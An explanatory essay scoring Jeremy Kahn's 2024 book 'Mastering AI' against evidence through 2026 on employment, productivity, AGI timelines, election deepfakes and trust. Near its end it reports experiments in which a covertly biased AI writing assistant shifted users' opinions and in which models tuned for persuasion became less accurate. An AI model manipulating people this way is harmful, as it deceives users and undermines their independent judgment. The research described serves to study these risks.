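# Jeremy Kahn's "Mastering AI" (2024): how its forecasts on work, democracy and risk have held up

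## What did Jeremy Kahn predict, and how can it be scored?

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the American business magazine, and the lead author of its AI newsletter, Eye on AI. He has covered AI since 2016, first at Bloomberg and then at Fortune, which he rejoined in 2019, according to his staff biography, Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn*. His book *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* went on sale in the United States on 9 July 2024, about 19 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it he makes predictions about jobs, inequality, corporate power, democracy and the chance of catastrophe.

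The book grew out of Kahn's cover story on OpenAI, which Fortune ran in January 2023. People then urged him to write something longer, he recalled in *Debunking AI myths*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Masters of Scale. He interviewed founders of three leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He also talked to dozens of startup founders, economists and philosophers, as well as artists and corporate executives, he wrote in *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (2024), the issue of Eye on AI published the day the book came out. At a launch event that Fortune filmed, the magazine's editor-in-chief asked whether he trusted the industry's leaders. "No, and none of us should," he answered, because companies have profit motives that do not always match what society wants.

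The thirteen chapters begin with a history of the field, then move outward from the individual, covering AI's effects on how people think, their relationships, their jobs, their companies and the economy as a whole. Kahn then discusses education, art, science and medicine, and the environment. The last three chapters are about democracy, war and human extinction. The title of the extinction chapter, "Lights Out for All of Us", comes from a warning by Altman.

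In the introduction to *Mastering AI* (2024), Kahn argues that AI can lead to a very good future, but only by a "narrow path". People have to design the software carefully, governments have to regulate it, and workers have to remain the machine's teammates rather than mere inspectors of its output. He expects this path to bring a productivity boom, faster growth, a personal tutor for every student and new medicines. Otherwise, he expects wider inequality and more concentrated power, and he fears for trust, democracy and peace.

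Kahn states some predictions more firmly than others, which matters for scoring them. In the introduction, he writes that inequality "will" get worse without the right government action, that synthetic content "may" destroy trust, and that a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability across practically all intellectual tasks, "could" threaten the human species. In the newsletter, he is firmer about trust, writing that AI "will" damage both trust and democracy if society gets its development and regulation wrong.

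Publishers Weekly's review, *Mastering AI* (2024), called the book a "shrewd first book" and one of the more convincing accounts of how AI will change society. Kirkus Reviews' review, also titled *Mastering AI*, found Kahn a reliable guide but thought he was weak on how to devise his "Goldilocks" solutions and put them into practice, given how badly political institutions have handled technology so far. This complaint in effect predicts that governments would do little. If that was right, the conditions Kahn attached to his warnings are met, and the warnings can be tested.

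### Three kinds of source

The most important sources are Kahn's own texts, which are the introduction, the newsletter, two excerpts and a summary. In the excerpt on jobs, which the website Big Think published, Kahn dismisses the prospect of mass unemployment and worries about wages and inequality instead. Mass unemployment here means a large and lasting rise in joblessness across the economy, as distinct from losses in particular occupations. The second excerpt, *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think* (2024), is about filter bubbles, which are flows of information that mostly confirm what a user already believes. In the summary, *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, written for the Next Big Idea Club, Kahn contrasts copilots, AI that assists a worker, with autopilots, AI that does the work without one.

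The phrase "within the next five years" comes from the publisher's description on NetGalley's page for *Mastering AI*. According to that description, AI will by then have disrupted almost every industry and made copilots a must for every knowledge worker. The description also mentions predictions "over the next decade" and uses the phrase "will argue" of Kahn, as if someone drafted it before he had finished writing. Because it is sales copy, its wording isn't evidence of his. The five-year horizon is better supported, because Kahn confirmed it in the autumn of 2024. He said on the podcast of Alation, a data company, that five years was "really the timeline I was kind of looking at in the book".

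Kahn spoke more loosely in his 2024 interviews than he wrote in the book, and he was more willing to give dates. In LS:N Global's *How to Master AI*, for example, he expected copilots built for particular industries to go mainstream by late 2025. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that companies already ahead in AI were likely to pull further ahead. On The MAD Podcast's *An inside look at "Mastering AI"* (2024), he said AI could create a "winner takes most" economy. These remarks show how he understood his forecasts, but scoring should follow the book where the two conflict.

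Kahn's statements conflict on how soon AI might equal people. In the jobs excerpt he writes that AI will not match human cognitive abilities across all tasks "anytime in the next few decades". At the Fortune launch event he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as a human being, might arrive within the next decade. He told Masters of Scale that he did not see the necessary breakthrough coming in three to five years, but that AGI was perhaps possible in ten and certainly possible in twenty. It is hard to reconcile these statements by reading "all tasks" more strictly than AGI, because in the Masters of Scale interview he defined AGI as having all of a human being's cognitive abilities. The conflict matters because his case against mass unemployment relies on the longest of these timelines.

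He also told Alation that a true AGI would have to learn from few examples, about as efficiently as a person does, whereas current systems need enormous amounts of training data. By that standard, a model could outperform professionals at a lot of office work and still not be an AGI.

### The forecasts

| Subject | Forecast | Source | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | AI will not lead to mass unemployment | Own text: Kahn, jobs excerpt; Kahn, summary | "Not anytime soon" in the summary | None |
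| Work | People will mostly use AI as a copilot, not an autopilot | Own text: Kahn, summary | None | None |
| Work | Every knowledge worker will need a copilot | Publisher: NetGalley | Five years | None |
| Work | Industry-specific copilots will go mainstream | Interview: LS:N Global | Late 2025 | None |
| Work | AI will depress wages and worsen inequality | Own text: Kahn, newsletter | None | Society gets AI's development and regulation wrong |
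| Work | AI should reduce income inequality | Own text: Kahn, summary | None | Firms do not treat AI only as a substitute for labor |
| Democracy | AI will boost fraud, cybercrime and misinformation, erode trust and hurt democracy | Own text: Kahn, newsletter | None | Society gets AI's development and regulation wrong |
| Democracy | Personal AI assistants will tighten filter bubbles | Own text: Kahn, Fortune excerpt | None | AI companies, prodded by governments, do not act together to prevent it |
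| Democracy | People will find it very hard to tell deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video of things a person never said or did) from the real thing | Interview: Alation | None | None |
| Corporate power | Power will become more concentrated | Own text: Kahn, introduction | None | Governments do not take the right action |
| Corporate power | Winner-take-all markets will spread across much of the economy | Publisher: NetGalley | None | Careless design and lax regulation |
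| Corporate power | Companies already ahead in AI will probably pull further ahead | Interview: MIT Sloan Management Review | None | None |
| Regulation | Government will act on AI, with the US perhaps behind other countries | Interview: Alation | "The next few years" | None |
| Regulation | The US will see little AI regulation, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI will go | Interview: Alation | The presidential term, by implication | Donald Trump wins the 2024 election |
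| Regulation | The EU's AI Act may become a de facto standard elsewhere, or some companies may do without Europe | Interview: Alation | None | None |
| Extreme risk | AI will not match people across all cognitive tasks | Own text: Kahn, jobs excerpt | "The next few decades" | None |
| Extreme risk | AGI will not arrive | Interview: Alation | Five years | None |
| Extreme risk | The chance that a superintelligence endangers humanity is "remote" but not zero | Own text: Kahn, newsletter | None | None |

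Kahn's forecasts on education, medicine, art and war fall outside the scoring.

### How the scoring works

The book was published just under 29 months before early December 2026. Nearly half the period of a five-year forecast has therefore passed, and about a quarter of a ten-year one. If "the next few decades" means thirty years, 8 percent of that period has passed, so forecasts for it can barely be tested yet.

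When a forecast can be scored also depends on whether Kahn said something would or would not happen. "No AGI within five years" could be proved wrong at any time before the 2029 deadline, but nobody can confirm it until then. A single law could confirm "Government will act in the next few years" early, but inaction can't refute it until that period ends. Two of the five verdicts therefore include the words "so far".

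- *Borne out so far*: events up to December 2026 match the forecast, and its condition, if it has one, holds.
- *Partly borne out*: one part of the forecast has come true and another has not, or the effect is real but clearly weaker than Kahn described.
- *Contradicted so far*: the condition holds, and events have gone the other way.
- *Too early to say*: most of the time still lies ahead, or the evidence is too thin or too mixed to point in one direction.
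- *Cannot be scored*: the condition never came about, or the wording fits any outcome.

Many entries in the table are conditional forecasts, meaning they predict what will happen if something else does. For example, Kahn told Alation that a Trump administration would want very little regulation, and that a Kamala Harris administration would largely continue Biden's approach and might back a comprehensive bill in Congress. Because Trump won the 2024 election, only the first forecast can be scored.

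"Without the right government action, inequality will become worse", from the introduction, is harder to score because it is conditional. A fall in inequality would count against Kahn only if governments had failed to act. If they had acted as he wished, he would have expected the fall. A scorer therefore has to check first whether governments took the "right" action, and that word is a problem. If any policy that disappoints can be judged afterwards not to have been the right one, no evidence could count against the forecast.

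The solution is to define "right" beforehand, using Kahn's own proposals. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Kahn calls for a strong national agency to oversee AI and suggests a robot tax on growing firms that automate while making mass layoffs. If a government has adopted nothing of the kind, the prediction's condition is met and the inequality statistics become relevant. Scoring the prediction as correct then requires both a rise in inequality and some sign that AI contributed, since share prices, tax cuts or interest rates can widen the gap between rich and poor without AI.

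The Brier score, the usual way to give a forecaster a single accuracy score, requires probabilities, and Kahn gave none for these forecasts in the introduction, the excerpts, the newsletter or his conversations with Alation, Masters of Scale and MIT Sloan Management Review. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Kahn instead called the existential risk "remote" and AGI "probably possible" but "not imminent", and said he was "pretty convinced" that government will act.

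If such words were turned into numbers, Kahn's scores would depend mostly on the numbers chosen. If "pretty convinced" is taken to mean 80 percent, he scores 0.04 if government acts; at 95 percent he scores 0.0025, which is sixteen times better. Counting verdicts wouldn't work well either, because the forecasts overlap. His views on mass unemployment, copilots and AGI all depend on one judgment about how much AI will be able to do without people, so if that judgment is wrong, several of them are likely to fail together.

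## Has AI left most people in work, as he expected?

AI has so far left most people in the United States in work. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, Fortune reported. Fourteen months earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within a few years. Amodei's deadline hasn't passed, but Kahn's calmer forecast has been more accurate so far, though the reasons he gave for it have held up less well.

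### Why he expected people to keep their jobs

Kahn begins the jobs excerpt with alarming estimates by others. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that almost half of US jobs were at high risk of automation within two decades. A later OECD study, using a different method, estimated that machines could fully automate less than 10 percent of jobs.

His first argument is historical. Cars ruined the horse-and-carriage trade but created far more jobs in factories, road building, oil and service stations. He also cites a Deloitte study of 144 years of British census data, which found twenty times as many accountants in 2011 as in 1871. Between 1992 and 2011 the number of typists in Britain fell by 57 percent while the number of management consultants rose by 365 percent.

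Kahn concedes that AI might break the pattern, because it affects so many industries at once, spreads quickly and competes with human brainpower. The combustion engine left horses without work because they had only muscle to offer, while people in the horse trade used their brains to find other jobs. Kahn writes that people will end up like the horses if AI beats them at every cognitive task.

Kahn thought AI was decades away from putting most people out of work. He relied on a study by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and others, which split 950 occupations into 18,000 tasks and found no occupation in which machine learning could do every task. He therefore expected people to keep their jobs and use AI as a copilot, and added that human-AI teams ("centaurs") outperform either humans or AI alone.

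This reasoning has two problems. The task study dates from 2018, before large language models could do much office work. An occupation can also survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. Suppose ten accountants each spend 40 percent of their week on tasks that AI takes over. Six can then do the work of ten, so all ten stay employed only if clients buy two-thirds more accounting.

In answer to the second problem, Kahn argues that demand for lawyers, accountants and software developers outstrips supply and that high fees keep small businesses from hiring them, so lower fees should bring in new clients. This is plausible for accounting but much less so for data entry, which few companies would buy more of just because the price fell.

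### Unemployment and the young

The Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured "observed exposure", which combines the tasks a language model could in theory do with data on what people use AI for, giving extra weight to automated uses. Kahn (2026) discussed the results in his newsletter, in *Will AI take your job?* AI could in theory do 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but observed exposure was 33 percent. In office administration the figures were 90 and about 40 percent. Some occupations had far higher observed exposure, including computer programmers at 75 percent and customer service representatives at 70 percent. Even in the most exposed fields, the economists found very little evidence of job losses.

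About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, fall outside the study because their tasks rarely appear in Anthropic's data. Leaving them out probably doesn't hide many job losses, since a chatbot can't do much of their work.

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks and largely absent where they use it as an assistant, which matches Kahn's distinction between autopilots and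 copilots. Kahn has treated the study with caution because it could not fully separate AI's effect from the reversal of pandemic overhiring. But Massenkoff and McCrory also found signs of slower hiring of young people in exposed jobs, according to Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026).

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than about 1 percent. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had many AI agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves.

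The two findings are compatible, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. This may not raise unemployment much either, because the official count includes only people actively looking for work, as TechInformed points out in its account of the Anthropic paper. A graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university is not counted. The unemployment rate is the right test of what Kahn predicted, but it can miss a good deal of harm.

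Hiring in general has been weak. US employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, according to revised figures reported by Fortune in February 2026. It is unclear how much of this slowdown is due to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 12,304 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first months of 2026, or 8 percent of all announced cuts, according to *Job disruption by AI remains limited* (2026). This count could be too high, since Kahn suspects some companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. He cites the payments firm Block, which tripled its workforce in the pandemic, though its finance chief denies the accusation. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised because of AI.

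Official projections point to slow decline in the occupations exposed to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 6 percent fewer computer programmers and 5 percent fewer customer service representatives in 2034 than in 2024, according to TechInformed. Across occupations, projected growth is modestly lower where observed exposure is higher, by 0.6 points for each extra 10 points of exposure. Kahn notes that such projections have usually got the direction right but little else.

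Kahn's forecast that "AI will not lead to mass unemployment" has therefore held up so far. He still holds this view but now states it more carefully. In 2024 he wrote that mass unemployment wasn't among the reasons to worry about AI. In March 2026 he said he doubted it would happen, but added that this "is not the same thing as saying your particular job is safe" and concluded that nobody knows.

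The number of one-person firms has risen 20 percent since 2025 while the formation of larger ones has stayed roughly flat, according to a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis cited by Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*. The institute attributes this to AI agents letting founders do without employees. The trend matters for his argument from history because car makers replaced the carriage trade's jobs by hiring in huge numbers. If AI's new industries consist largely of people working alone, they will replace lost jobs more slowly.

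### Copilots, autopilots and centaurs

Professional firms still mostly use AI as a copilot. AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, reported on interviews with senior people at 11 such firms around the world. The firms mainly used AI in the middle of a task, while human experts framed the problem at the start and judged the output at the end.

Software development has moved further toward full automation. Kahn wrote in a March 2026 newsletter that developers had seen a sharp rise in automation over the previous six months, though he rejected the idea that other knowledge workers would see the same within 12 to 18 months. The newsletter also reported that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes after a series of outages, some of them linked to AI coding tools.

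Investors are betting on autopilots elsewhere too. Kahn (2026), in *Are services the new software?*, profiled Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who thinks startups should sell finished outcomes rather than AI tools. A small business would buy completed accounts instead of software for its bookkeeper. In November Kahn himself told businesses to prepare for "a world where AI agents do more of the work" (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*). The forecast that people will mostly use AI as a copilot holds for most offices in 2026, but software development is moving away from it.

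Kahn's claim about centaurs, or teams of people and AI, was too broad when he made it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two in decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review, and did better in creating content. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

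Later studies often leave out the important comparison with AI working alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. That is good evidence for using AI, but the experiment had no AI-only condition. The meta-analysis also implies that the advantage of centaurs is partly temporary, because as models improve, there are more tasks where a human partner adds nothing. People may still be needed in such tasks to take responsibility or catch rare disasters, but that is a different argument from Kahn's.

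### Could a bookkeeper do an accountant's work?

Kahn's most hopeful forecast is that AI will help people without professional qualifications move into professional work. In the Alation interview, he gives the example of a bookkeeper with a two-year degree who uses a copilot to do some of the accounting for public companies. The US is short of accountants, and he thinks many people whom the economy pushed into retail and hospitality could return to the middle class this way.

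There is evidence for part of this. In *Generative AI at Work*, first published in 2023, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents solved about 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced and skilled solved about a third more, while the best agents gained little. The other agents seem to have picked up the best agents' habits through the assistant.

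But all of those people already had the job. Kahn's forecast requires employers to open professional work to outsiders, and the signs of that are discouraging. Young people's employment at the bottom of exposed occupations has fallen in relative terms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026) argues that AI is eroding the apprenticeship layer in which firms have trained and assessed their future partners. Juniors used to learn through repetition, and AI now does much of the repetitive work. The firms AB magazine covered need expertise at both the start and the end of a task, which favors the experienced accountant over the bookkeeper.

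Kahn saw at least some of the danger to these firms. In April 2025 Fortune ran his newsletter about them under a headline that described AI as both a big help and a "potential existential threat".

Pay has barely moved in the studies that measured it. The Stanford economists found that firms had adjusted employment rather than wages, and the Danish study found no change in earnings. It is too early to say whether AI will narrow inequality, as Kahn hoped, or widen it, as he feared. The workers most exposed to AI tend to be better educated and better paid, so if AI cut their incomes, inequality could fall even if no lower-paid workers moved up.

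### The productivity boom

Kahn told Alation to expect a "huge uplift in labor productivity" from AI. ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, summarizes a November 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 20.5 percent of those who had used generative AI in the past week said it saved them at least four hours. But only 28 percent of respondents had used it in the past month, so fewer than 6 percent of all respondents reported saving that much.

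By early 2025 Kahn was more guarded. In *AI is everywhere except in worker productivity stats*, Kahn (2025) contrasted the claims of enthusiastic executives with the experience of Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who had seen no fundamental change from AI coding tools. The software company Intuit told Kahn that coding assistants had made its developers 15 percent more productive. He found it hard to tell real gains from what an HSBC executive called "success theater". He also recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity accelerated only from 1995, once firms had reorganized their work, and Kahn thought AI's gains might likewise take a few more years to show.

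Economists disagreed about whether the 2025 figures showed an effect from AI. The US economy grew by 2.2 percent, according to an Economist article that The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The 181,000 new jobs were about 0.1 percent of total employment, so output per job rose by roughly 2 percent. Brynjolfsson read the weak hiring and steady growth as the start of an AI take-off. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, Fortune reported. Growth of 2 percent is decent but not a boom, and a single year of data can't show what caused it. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Bove (2026), thought a boom might already be starting and might become clear only in retrospect.

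A National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 executives in four countries, which Fortune covered in February 2026, found that about two-thirds used AI, but only for around an hour and a half a week. The vast majority saw little effect on their firms. In a more recent McKinsey survey that Kahn cites, about 37 percent of respondents said AI had added to their organization's earnings, and most of them called the gain small, according to Estrada.

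Some of the benefit may never appear in the statistics. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed and his colleagues had analyzed about 490,000 earnings calls and found that AI's share of companies' comments about productivity had risen from almost nothing before ChatGPT to roughly 15 percent. Ozkan explains the missing gains by saying that when AI makes something abundant, such as marketing copy, its price drops. Customers are better off, but the measured value of output hardly changes. It is too early to say whether the boom will come.

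### How far has AI caught up with people?

In 2024 Kahn wrote that AI "isn't nearly as good at planning, or at developing novel ideas" as people. His list of weaknesses had changed somewhat by March 2026, when he wrote in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that models hallucinate, struggle with long-horizon planning and can't learn from experience as a person does. He cited a test by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that divides general intelligence into ten areas. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent on it; a score of 100 would match a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind researchers also described current models as "jagged", better than most people at mathematics and worse than average at understanding social situations.

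The claim about novel ideas turned out to be wrong within the year. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the field's most famous conjectures. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades takes new ideas, and often a long plan too. Mathematics has an advantage over most work because a proof can be checked step by step, but Kahn made no exception for it in his original statement.

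He reported this in "Welcome to the singularity", which Fortune published in November. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up with. In the article, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe claim that it has arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only that we are in "the foothills". Kahn himself thinks something is happening but it isn't clear what, and that whether it counts as a singularity may be a matter of interpretation. He does treat the "extraordinary acceleration of change", and AI's part in it, as beyond dispute. That is a stronger view of AI's pace than he took in the book, but it is not a prediction of mass unemployment.

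It is too early to say whether AI will take decades to match people at every cognitive task, but the evidence since 2024 makes that timeline look too long. Kahn had relied on it to treat the horse analogy as a distant concern.

Kahn's jobs forecast can hold even if AI outperforms people at some tasks. In an interview with Fortune, McCrory describes jobs as bundles of tasks, and a model can be superhuman at one task while a person still has to do the rest. Adoption is also slower than invention, and Massenkoff and McCrory point to legal limits, the need for special software and the need for people to check results. Kahn thinks checking slows adoption most in many fields, because there is no good way to automate it. These limits give workers time, but some could disappear quickly if models learn to check their own work reliably.

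In his horse analogy, Kahn says horses lost their comparative advantage, but he describes the loss of an absolute advantage, meaning being better at the task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or hold 20 client meetings, while a person can manage one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meeting it holds, while the person gives up only one. As long as AI capacity is scarce, it makes sense to leave meetings to people. Horses were replaced because their work became worth less than their feed. For people the equivalent would be a collapse in wages, which could begin while most of them still had jobs. Earlier work by the economist Anton Korinek, described in Project Liberty's *The AI jobs crisis*, found that past a certain point in the transition to AGI, wages and labor's share of the economy could fall sharply even as output grew.

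## Has AI misinformation harmed elections and democracy?

Kahn was relaxed about jobs, but at the launch event that Fortune filmed, he said he was "super pessimistic" about AI's near-term effect on democracy. Political fakes have since become far more common in the United States, but nobody has shown that they changed the result of an election. It is harder to tell whether they are wearing down trust, which was one of his main fears.

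In the book's introduction, Kahn writes that synthetic content "may obliterate trust and shred the already threadbare fabric of our democracy". He told Alation that this might happen because AI makes it easier to produce convincing falsehoods in bulk, so fact-checkers and news organizations fall behind and voters struggle to tell what is authentic. He also worried about politicians getting hold of persuasive chatbots.

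He didn't say in any of these places that AI would swing an election. More falsehoods, changed votes and lower trust can each occur without the others. Many fakes can circulate during an election without changing any votes, and people can stop believing real footage even if no fake has ever fooled them.

Bode and Groome (2026) point out in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that the United States still has no federal law on AI in elections. The country therefore seems to meet the condition Kahn attached to his warning in the newsletter.

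### The flood that didn't come in 2024

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the 2024 evidence in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Many of the studies they cite counted how many viral or misleading items involved AI. In India, researchers analyzed 2 million WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In the United States, about 6 percent of the election falsehoods that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI.

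Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined individual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the same institute. Half of the uses weren't deceptive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They argued that the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI.

Such counts include only the fakes that somebody recognized, so the best ones may be missing. But Simon and Altay also cite evidence that voters are hard to persuade by any means. In one field experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. A deepfake might do more than an ad because it looks like evidence, and it might matter more in the last days of a campaign. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a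 fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. He lost, but Slovaks' distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment may explain both his defeat and the clip's popularity. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

The year was quiet partly because campaigns held back. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that they were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly. That was a reason to expect more fakes once campaigns became less cautious, and they soon did. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped to normalize it.

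### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. By 4 September 2026, it had identified 164 such ads, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Furuta (2026), in *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか*, reported that the project had found 289 ads and more than $187 million in spending by 29 October.

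The increase is enormous, but the count includes anything AI "generated or enhanced", even images that deceive nobody. The spending figure is what sponsors paid to run the ads. The project finds the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it probably misses many.

Some of the ads were deepfakes. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm made a realistic fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reciting posts he had written years earlier and adding "So true" after one of them. It was labeled "AI-generated" in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America", according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

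Foreign governments have also used AI to spread misinformation. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published them. This resembles the cheap, convincing falsehoods Kahn described, and his forecast that AI would boost misinformation has held up so far.

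Kahn's forecast that people would find deepfakes very hard to recognize also seems to be holding up. In a Utah Valley University study, viewers rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos, and the fakes swayed opinion just as effectively, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. When the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots in 2026, most of them couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video either, even when they had made the material themselves, Ahmed writes.

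There is little sign that the ads changed the results. Republican candidates and groups accounted for more than 90 percent of the spending on AI ads, but their party lost both houses of Congress. Talarico won. In Maine, a fake video that seemed to show the Democratic Senate candidate threatening campaign staff circulated in the week before the vote, but the candidate still won by more than seven points. Furuta notes that a Republican House candidate in Wisconsin who posted several fake videos of an opponent lost.

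But the side with more AI ads could have lost by even more without them. A proper test would compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads, and no such comparison for the midterms had appeared by early December. The assessments so far are the judgments of journalists and campaign professionals. In NPR's post-mortem, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

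Labels may have made some of the ads less persuasive. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos and found that viewers became significantly more distrustful of what they saw, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Labels help only if people notice them, so the small type on the Talarico ad matters. The experiment also suggests that a label wrongly applied to a real video could discredit it.

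### Trust

In response to the finding of small effects on votes, people who worry about AI and democracy can make a good argument that votes are the wrong thing to measure. After the 2024 elections, NPR (2024) quoted one observer who saw "a general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up". Before the midterms, experts told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters might fall for fakes and also start to doubt what is real.

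On election night, for example, a reporter posted a photograph from a Democratic gathering in Michigan, and a fashion journalist noticed that a Chanel bag in it didn't match any real model. Furuta recounts that people then argued over whether the picture was AI-generated. The bag didn't affect anyone's vote, but people could doubt a photograph of a crime in the same way.

There is little experimental evidence for this effect. Simon and Altay cite a small German study in which seeing deepfakes made people rate all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. There is also limited evidence for the "liar's dividend", the benefit politicians gain by dismissing genuine recordings as AI. Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying. They argue that people judge a video largely by who published it, so a large number of fakes could lead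 them to rely more on outlets they already trust.

Surveys can't yet show whether AI has reduced trust in the media. In September 2025 Gallup found that 28 percent of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, the lowest figure it had recorded. But trust had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, and an extra drop of one point a year from AI would be hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Kahn made a similar point in his introduction, where he called AI's effect on distrust in media "a difference of degree, not necessarily of kind".

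It is too early to say whether AI is eroding trust or harming democracy. Slow damage is plausible, but a forecast of slow, hard-to-measure damage is also hard to disprove. Kahn's forecast would look stronger if trust fell faster than its earlier trend in countries with many deepfakes, or if experiments showed that people who see fakes keep disbelieving true reports for months. If neither happens over the next few election cycles, it would be reasonable to count that against his forecast.

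### Can chatbots change people's minds?

Kahn was right that chatbots are persuasive. In the filter-bubble excerpt, he describes a Cornell experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions without arguing with them. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, calls this "latent persuasion". Maurice Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues reported the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to suggest text favoring one side. People with an assistant wrote more in favor of its side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. People might be swayed by seeing their own name on an argument, as well as by the argument itself.

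Two much larger projects, both published in December 2025, tested open persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

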